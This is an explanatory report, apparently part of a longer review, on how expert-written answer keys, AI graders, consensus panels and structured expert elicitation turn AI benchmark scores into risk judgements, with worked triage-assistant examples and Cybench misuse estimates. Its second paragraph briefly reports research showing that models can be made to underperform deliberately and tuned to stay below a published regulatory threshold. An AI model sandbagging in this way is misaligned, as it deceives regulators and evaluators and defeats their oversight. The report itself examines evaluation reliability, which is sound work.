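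Evaluation cards are meant to make selective and incomplete reporting visible. Reuel and colleagues' version combines a description of the benchmark, the settings of the run and details of the model in a single record. It flags missing information, scores reported only by the developer, and scores that differ between parties. A summary view presents these warnings in plain language for regulators. The researchers interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, who were generally positive, and one said the cards saved a great deal of time. But nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve people's decisions, and they can't reveal results that a company never published.

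Several of the regulators' texts call for thresholds fixed in advance, but few benchmark designers seem to register their plans before testing. Reuel and colleagues' records include a field for a link to such a registration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, although the field is new and few designers may know of it. None of these audits compared the reliability of claims made with and without a fixed threshold. The researchers who made models underperform also found that they could adjust the models to hit particular scores, so a developer could in principle train a model to stay below a published regulatory threshold.

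## Experts as the source of right answers

Experts help produce a benchmark score before a regulator asks other experts what it means. They write the reference answers, draw up the rubrics (lists of marking criteria) and grade answers that have no fixed key. In the triage benchmark, a clinician decided that one patient should go to the emergency room today and another could see a doctor tomorrow, and the assistant lost a mark whenever it advised otherwise. If the clinician's decisions were wrong, the assistant's 95% score is wrong too.

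### Agreement beyond chance

Nobody can look up the right answer to most triage cases, so evaluators usually check experts against each other. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but it flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two clinicians grade the assistant's advice to 200 patients:

| | Second clinician: acceptable | Second clinician: unacceptable | Total |
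|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: acceptable | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| First clinician: unacceptable | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But if they had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would have agreed on $0.85\times0.90+0.15\times0.10=78\%$. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they filled. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

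$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.78}{1-0.78}\approx0.32.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because the clinicians agreed on only ten of the 40 answers that at least one of them called unacceptable. If each had accepted half of the answers, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

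Caban (2026) explains in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa suits two fixed graders who both mark every item. Fleiss' kappa handles larger panels with the same number of graders for each item. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing grades and rating scales, where 1 against 5 is a worse disagreement than 4 against 5. Many researchers call any value above 0.61 "substantial", following a scale that Landis and Koch devised for behavioural science. Caban sees no reason why that scale should apply to AI and proposes at least 0.80 for scores that decide deployment or compliance, though his threshold is also a convention. Of 55 papers he surveyed on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

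### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a benchmark asks only whether each patient needs emergency care, and 90% of its labels are correct. A perfect system disagrees with every wrong label and scores 90%. A system that is right 95% of the time matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If its errors are independent of the experts' errors, it scores

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86.$$

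An evaluator who knew how accurate the labels were could work backwards from 86% to the true 95%. But independence is doubtful, because language models learn from many of the same textbooks and guidelines as the experts. Let $a$ be the system's true accuracy, $q$ the accuracy of the labels and $c$ the share of cases on which both are wrong. The system and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the score is

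$$s=a+q-1+2c.$$

The more errors they share, the higher the score:

| System | True accuracy | Score against labels that are 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Errs independently of the experts | 95% | 86% |
| Errs only where the experts also err | 95% | 95% |
| Makes exactly the experts' errors | 90% | 100% |

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that copies every mistake scores ten points higher than one that answers everything correctly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a calculation by Chen, Mermel and Liu that when experts reproduce their labels only 70% of the time, an AI system's agreement with them can range from 40% to 100%. The formula gives the same range when the system and the labels are each right 70% of the time. If a test has several urgency levels, the system and the expert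 can both be wrong but choose different levels, so their errors raise the score only when they choose the same wrong level.

Experts' independent errors make a good system look worse than it is, which is unfair to the company but fairly safe for patients. Shared errors are more dangerous because they hide bad advice. A larger test will not reveal them, and neither will a high kappa, because two clinicians who learned the same outdated rule will agree perfectly.

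### What three groups of experts agreed on

Recent studies have measured agreement among doctors, lawyers and researchers. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the grades that physicians gave to AI responses in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, asked people with legal training to rate whether fictional AI systems complied with the EU AI Act. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers judge research proposals. The chance-corrected figures below for HealthBench and TASTE are approximate and derived from the raw agreement.

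| Benchmark | Graders | Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians, usually two per item | Whether a response meets a criterion | 77.5% | About 0.37 |
| AIReg-Bench | Six legal experts, three per item | Probability of compliance, from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 (alpha) |
| TASTE, initial judgements | Ten researchers, four per group of proposals | Which of two proposals is better | 53% | About 0.06 |
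| TASTE, final benchmark | The same researchers | The same, on selected pairs | 77% | About 0.54 |

None of them reaches Caban's 0.80. The mix of easy and hard items affects every figure, so the rows don't rank the professions. Marino and colleagues, for instance, had a language model write some documents to comply with the law and others to break it, and experts can separate such documents more easily than borderline ones.

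In the HealthBench data, which cover 60,896 judgements, physicians disagreed on 25.8% of items about emergency referrals and 30.0% of items about seeking more context, both skills central to a triage assistant's work. Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of this disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

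Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. This explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Benchmark designers can still get more agreement by writing complete and unambiguous cases, but those cases will look less like messages from real patients.

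Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from individual doctors grading inconsistently. HealthBench can't show how much, because no physician graded the same item twice. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a sample with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Individual tendencies mattered far more among the lawyers and law students of AIReg-Bench. One gave scores that were on average 0.917 points lower than the others', and another gave scores that were 0.600 points higher. Without those two, alpha would rise from 0.651 to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them to avoid choosing their experts after seeing the results, and it isn't obvious that the outliers were the ones misreading the law. The experts disagreed most about Article 10 and about Article 15, which covers accuracy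 and is where benchmark scores are most relevant.

In TASTE, a language model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers rated each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Their initial preferences agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the comparison included only revised judgements in which a researcher had strong confidence.

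Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 53% before discussion and 49% after it across all levels of confidence. The gain came from discussion and confidence together, and the strong-confidence group supplied only 65 of the 353 comparisons. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which brought estimated agreement to 77% on 92 pairs. This is a sensible way to build a test with reliable labels. But if the triage company kept only the cases on which its clinicians were confident, it would remove many of the hard ones, and its score would no longer apply to the full range of patients.

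### When the system is better than the key

Errors in expert labels matter more as systems improve. Suppose experts mislabel 2% of cases and their errors are independent of the system's. Wrong labels then cause about 8% of the mistakes counted against a system that is 80% accurate, but about two thirds of those counted against one that is 99% accurate.

Physicists have found errors in the expert solutions used to mark a benchmark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, each with a solution from a specialist. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working with a coding tool and web access, got 49 right after corrections to the solutions. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems,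 the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases.

The correction was possible because a physicist can redo a calculation and see where it went wrong. It also helped that Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, so an answer that matches the key is strong evidence that both are right. A match on whether a patient needs emergency care is much weaker evidence, because there are only two possible answers.

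Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a system's score but never lower it. If the triage company asked clinicians to re-examine the 50 cases marked wrong and they overturned 20 labels, its score would rise to 97%. The same clinicians might have found cases among the 950 matches where the assistant and the key were both wrong. The company should therefore also have them review a random sample of matches, without telling them which answer came from the assistant. If they checked 300 and found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate among matches, or roughly ten of the 950. The review would still miss any error that the reviewers shared.

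### Validating an AI grader

Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers. They usually validate a model grader by comparing its grades with human ones. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports the same for Gemma-4-31B. The model scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves, on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally.

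Yet two graders that both pass this check can give very different scores. The MeditronFO team used Gemma to grade an open model from OpenAI and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on its hard questions and 6.4 points lower on the subset based on physicians' consensus. Slight differences in how the two teams ran the model may explain part of this. The MeditronFO team decided to compare models only when the same grader had scored them. That doesn't solve the problem for a regulator with a fixed pass mark, because the choice of grader could decide whether a product passes.

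An agreement rate hides such differences because it counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. Suppose physicians would accept 900 of 1,000 answers. A grader that wrongly accepts 50 and wrongly rejects 50 agrees with them 90% of the time and reports the correct score, 90%. A grader that accepts all 1,000, including any dangerous ones, has the same agreement rate but reports a score of 100%.

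A high correlation with expert scores can also hide leniency. In AIReg-Bench, OpenAI's o3 mini ranked the documents slightly closer to the experts' order than Claude Sonnet 4 did, with a correlation of 0.798 against 0.779. But on the five-point scale, o3 mini scored the documents an average of 0.74 points above the experts' median, while Claude scored them 0.15 below. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on the other three measures.

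The best model in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but seven of the 120 documents. Its weighted kappa with the median was 0.863, well above the experts' alpha of 0.651. This doesn't show that it judges compliance better than a lawyer, because alpha compares individual experts, and the median of three opinions is steadier than any one of them. A model can also look reliable because it is consistent, a point Borgohain and Mariathas make about a study in which a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other.

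AI graders are weaker where experts' preferences are hard to predict. On TASTE, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. An evaluator can detect this bias without human labels by running each comparison in both orders.

### Independence of adjudicators

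The FDA suggests that adjudicators be independent, and this extends to AI graders. Innolitics quotes the discussion paper as saying that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", and takes this to mean that AI graders are admissible if they are independent and qualified. The firm has been asking the FDA to accept them since 2024 and sells help with building them. It argues that a company could have people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and leave the rest to a model. It has also proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the grader against an acceptance rate above 95%, and that a second model check the grader.

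A grader could meet a 95% standard and still misjudge 50 of 1,000 triage answers, which is as many as the assistant got wrong. If the grader accepted all 50 of those wrong answers, the assistant would score 100%. An audit would need to report separately how many unacceptable answers the grader caught, and include enough unacceptable answers to measure this.

A grader independent of the company that built an AI system can still make the same errors as the system. For example, the triage company could hire an outside laboratory whose grader runs on the same foundation model as the assistant. If that model doesn't treat jaw pain as a possible sign of a heart attack, the assistant may reassure a patient whose heart attack presents that way, and the grader may approve the advice. Using a model from another developer reduces the risk, but models trained on similar text can share gaps. The practical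 test is to give the grader answers known to be bad, including some the assistant produced, and count how many it accepts.

### Votes, panels and outcomes

Evaluators who use several experts have to combine the experts' opinions into one reference answer. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three clinicians are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This gain can disappear if some cases are harder for everyone. If the clinicians are always right on 80% of cases and right half the time on the other 20%, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as each clinician alone. HealthBench physicians disagreed more on some kinds of case than on others, so real votes probably gain less than the first calculation suggests. Most HealthBench items also had only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

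A vote also discards dissent. Three AIReg-Bench experts scored one credit-scoring document 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, "very high probability of compliance", although one of the three thought the opposite. The dissenter may have misread the document or noticed a violation the others missed.

Discussion in a consensus panel can show why experts disagree. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers' discussions, they attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work, both of which discussion can settle. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. A panel can compromise on these, but the compromise doesn't show which answer is right. TASTE's overall agreement with outside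 researchers did not rise after discussion, so members of a unanimous panel may have moved closer to each other's views but no closer to anyone else's. Having experts record their answers before they talk at least preserves the original disagreement.

Of these standards, only later outcomes can expose an error that all the experts share. If the assistant and three clinicians thought a patient had indigestion and a blood test that night showed a heart attack, the test settles the diagnosis. It doesn't fully settle what the advice should have been, because advice that was sound given the information available can still end badly. Outcomes are also easier to find for some patients than for others. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the assistant caught 190 of 200 emergencies and missed ten. If only four of the ten missed patients later came to a hospital that shared its records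 with the company, the company would calculate a sensitivity of 97.9% instead of 95%.

The company could use all three methods where each works best. Clinicians would first mark every case separately, a panel would discuss the cases they disagreed on, and hospital records would replace opinion wherever follow-up was complete. Borgohain and Mariathas would also have evaluators report consensus and contested cases separately. Suppose the clinicians agreed on 800 of the 1,000 triage cases, and the assistant matched them on 790 of those and matched the final answer on 160 of the 200 contested cases. The total is still 950, but the ten failures on agreed cases are probably real mistakes, so the regulator should look at those first.

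## Experiments in which experts turn scores into risk estimates

Even with a perfect answer key, someone has to turn the benchmark score into an estimate of risk. If the triage assistant gets 95% of its written cases right, for example, how often will patients at home come to harm? One way to estimate this is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability estimates. Most experiments that apply it to benchmark scores concern general-purpose language models that criminals might misuse, not medical devices. But the experts in them, like the regulator's advisers, have to judge what a test result implies outside the test.

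### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts receive the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds typically take three to four months, and that a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years.

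The method can handle large groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a three-round study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. The organisers collected the answers anonymously and published only aggregates. The University of Queensland (2026) says this limited how much individual interests could influence the results.

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a first estimate. The group then discusses the estimates, each expert gives a second one, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. In the full version, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and then her confidence that the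 truth lies between the two extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this four-step format because it reduces overconfidence.

### The SaferAI pilot

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, ran a small test of IDEA on benchmark scores. The test, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

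The scenario was a cyberattack by a criminal group on a large company. It had six parts: the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, three stages an attack has to get through, and the damage if it succeeds. The pilot covered only the middle stage, in which the group develops and deploys malicious software. The experts had to assume that the first stage had succeeded and that the group had full access to the language model's abilities.

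The organisers told the experts that professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at this stage without a language model at 25%. The experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimated the chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

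Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, two left halfway through, and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two of the seven because they had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The main estimates were a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

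The experts had worked in two separate groups, and the published answers show how far apart the groups ended up:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A's average | Group B's average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

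These are the revised estimates, and the top two rows include the two people who left early. On the hardest task, the three remaining members of group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both answered 38%. The average is 58%, but none of the five gave a figure between 40% and 65%. The two groups were each fairly sure of a different answer, but a reader who saw only the published range might think all five experts were unsure.

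### The inference gap

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that a competition exercise is an isolated puzzle, while a real operation involves many connected problems. Group B also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

Murray and colleagues call this distance between an evaluation result and its real-world implication the inference gap. The groups had the same information about what the model could do but disagreed about what it meant, so a more precise score would not have resolved their disagreement. The pilot's organisers conclude that building more competition exercises won't help. They recommend tests closer to the harm itself, such as trials that measure how much a model helps real people. They also recommend combining tests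 with independent weaknesses and studying why experts disagree about whether a test is valid.

Clinicians advising on the triage assistant could disagree in the same way. Some might think a program that handles difficult written cases will also handle patients, and others that written cases leave out the hard part, working out what is wrong with someone who describes their symptoms badly.

Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but not between the groups. On the four-hour task, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two members moved from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. On the last task, one member of group B noted that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard an exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

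The groups were too small to show how much of the gap came from the discussions and how much from who happened to be in each group. Having two groups still helped, because group A's three answers on the hardest task were within five points of each other and would have looked like a consensus on their own. The TASTE researchers in the previous section similarly found that talking did not raise their overall agreement with people outside the conversation.

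Anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number the person has already seen, may also have affected the pilot's estimates. Every expert started from the 25% baseline, and nobody's final answer on any task was below it. Group B's low figures may reflect a considered view or a reluctance to move far from 25%. Some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. To measure these effects, the organisers would have needed enough experts to give some a different baseline or a shuffled task order.

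Part of the disagreement may have come from the wording. Participants asked how well defended the company was, how skilled the criminals were, how long they had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts made slightly different assumptions when answering.

### Cybench in 2026

At the time of the pilot, the leading models reliably solved most of the tasks that took human teams up to about half an hour but few of the harder ones, and a model that solved everything was hypothetical. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best systems went from solving under 20% of a set of 33 Cybench challenges to above 80% within two years, with three attempts at each, so the test no longer separates the strongest models. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94% (interval 87% to 99%) even with a cap on spending. Anthropic's *System Card*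 (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a perfect score on the 35 challenges the company runs, and Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated.

The condition in the pilot's last question has therefore been met. By the experts' estimates, a criminal group with unrestricted access to such a model now has a 38% to 75% chance of success at this stage, compared with 25% without one. These estimates are hard to check because attackers do not publish their failures.

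The argument between the two groups has also come up again in public. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about what follows from them.

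### From one step to nine scenarios

SaferAI went on to estimate whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios. In each, the expected annual damage is a product:

$$\text{risk}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

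Multiplying four factors to estimate the total lets readers see which factor affects it most, and lets experts who disagree see which factors they disagree on. It also multiplies their differences, so if one expert's figure is twice another's on all four factors, their totals differ 16-fold.

The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this larger study, and nine took part. They made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, using Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which is based on real software vulnerabilities. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten risk factors at five levels of difficulty, each with a range and reasons. After the first round, the experts met for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and then gave a second set of estimates.

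The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Estimates of quantities also varied more when the model could supposedly solve harder tasks. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 1. Some experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

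Murray and colleagues had no true values to check the answers against, so they tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they correlated the width of the stated range with the distance between the best guess and the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the group as when they were near it. This measures consistency with colleagues rather than calibration, because an expert who confidently disagrees with the group scores badly even when she is right and the other eight are wrong.

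There were too few human experts for the other eight scenarios, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. Both kinds of panel estimated the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

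With the AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the model tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Panels of simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI studies with simulated panels, one run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In the pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The model may share group A's assumptions, so this agreement doesn't show that the group was right.

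The simulated panels were more useful for finding a fault in the questions. In the ransomware study, they gave surprisingly low estimates of the ransom a victim would pay. The briefing listed both the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay, $550,000. The question was only about the amount, but the written reasoning showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Two people in SaferAI's pilot also misread the question, but a human panel is expensive to reconvene.

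Agreement within a simulated panel is weak evidence of certainty, because five personas on one model are closer to one expert than to five. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on a question with a known answer, asking them to predict an AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark from other agents' results. The two most advanced models were off by about 5 points on average. Their stated ranges were less reliable and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Because the panels predicted one score from other scores, the test provides little evidence of how well they can estimate harm from a score, which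 is where the human groups disagreed.

### Cooke's classical model

Both SaferAI studies weighted their experts equally and did not measure how good each one was at estimating. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, measures this with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the experts had to predict future food prices, so the facilitator first asked them about past price changes.

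Suppose a regulator wants three clinicians to estimate the risk from the triage assistant. The regulator first asks them 20 seed questions about records she already holds, such as the percentage of callers told to stay at home by a particular nurse line who needed hospital care within a week. For each question, a clinician gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the clinician is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in them, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20.

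Write $p_i$ for these expected shares, $s_i$ for the shares that actually occur and $N$ for the number of questions. The calibration score is

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right).$$

The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so it is near 1 for a good expert and near 0 for a poor one.

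Calibration alone would reward vagueness, because anyone can capture the truth with very wide ranges. The information score corrects for this. If $r_i$ is the share of the whole possible range that the $i$th interval takes up, the score for one question is

$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i},$$

and the model averages it over all the questions. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the range scores 0, and one who concentrates it in a narrow band scores higher.

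Imagine that on a typical question, where the answer could lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, Dr Ames answers 10, 30 and 60, Dr Birch answers 10, 20 and 30, and Dr Cole answers 18, 20 and 22. If their ranges are about this wide throughout, the scores might look like this:

| Clinician | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 35% |
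| Birch | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 65% |
| Cole | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.60 | 0.02 | 0% |

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if her calibration is below a cutoff, here 0.05. Cole is very precise but gets zero weight, because eight of the 20 true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. Birch gets more weight than Ames because she is much more informative and her calibration is still acceptable.

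The regulator now asks the experts for the chance that the assistant will seriously harm more than ten patients in its first year. Ames says 30%, Birch 10% and Cole 80%. The panel's combined estimate is 40% with equal weights and 17% with Cooke's weights. If the regulator would refuse approval at anything above 25%, she would refuse it with equal weights but not with Cooke's.

The weights can also depend on the number of seed questions. If the clinicians had answered only ten, and the true values had fallen in the same proportions across Cole's intervals, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and he would have stayed in the panel. The formula also treats the questions as independent, so if most of them concern one hospital, it counts a single misconception about that hospital many times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a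 correction based on a design effect, which statisticians also use for benchmark cases that come in groups.

### Whether weighting beats a simple average

The usual evidence for Cooke's method is Cooke and Goossens's comparison across 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 44 of the 45 studies. In 27, performance weighting scored higher than both equal weighting and relying on the best expert alone.

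The same paper raises two objections. Cooke and Goossens scored the methods by calibration multiplied by information, which is also the quantity used to set the weights, and they scored them on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Both choices favour the method that uses those weights. A fairer test, called cross-validation, sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest.

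*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites three studies as evidence that weighting experts equally works about as well as other schemes, or only slightly worse. One, by Flandoli and colleagues, used cross-validation.

How much weighting helps probably depends on how uneven the panel is. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's approach to panels of AI models and found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but fragile when some were unreliable. In the clinicians' example, too, nearly all the benefit comes from removing Cole. Ames and Birch alone, with equal weights, would have given 20%, close to the 17% from the full calculation. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that Cooke's approach gives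 poor performers a weight of zero. A regulator with a panel of strong experts might gain little from weighting them, but she can't know the panel is strong until she has asked the seed questions.

### How forecasts about AI turned out

In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI progress on two hard benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress and that experts expected even less.

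A larger test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are known. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what then happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
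| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four related questions can't establish anyone's calibration, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would make all four forecasts wrong. Forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using a panel but not relying on any particular member.

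In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting.

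Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test.

The mistake about timing undermines the baseline too. An expert who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk after the milestone at 1.5%, can't consistently give the milestone more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This limit need not hold exactly for group medians, but the low baseline makes sense only if the milestone was unlikely. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate falls from 1.5% to 0.4% if developers protect their models and companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA have to screen orders.

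A third study by the institute found the opposite error. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work.

| | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
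| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The people who knew the laboratory work best made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain.

Experts in these studies underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated what novices could do with it, so a regulator can't correct their forecasts with a single adjustment. Revising their estimates of AI upwards, based on the errors in their benchmark forecasts, would have made their forecasts of the trial with novices worse.

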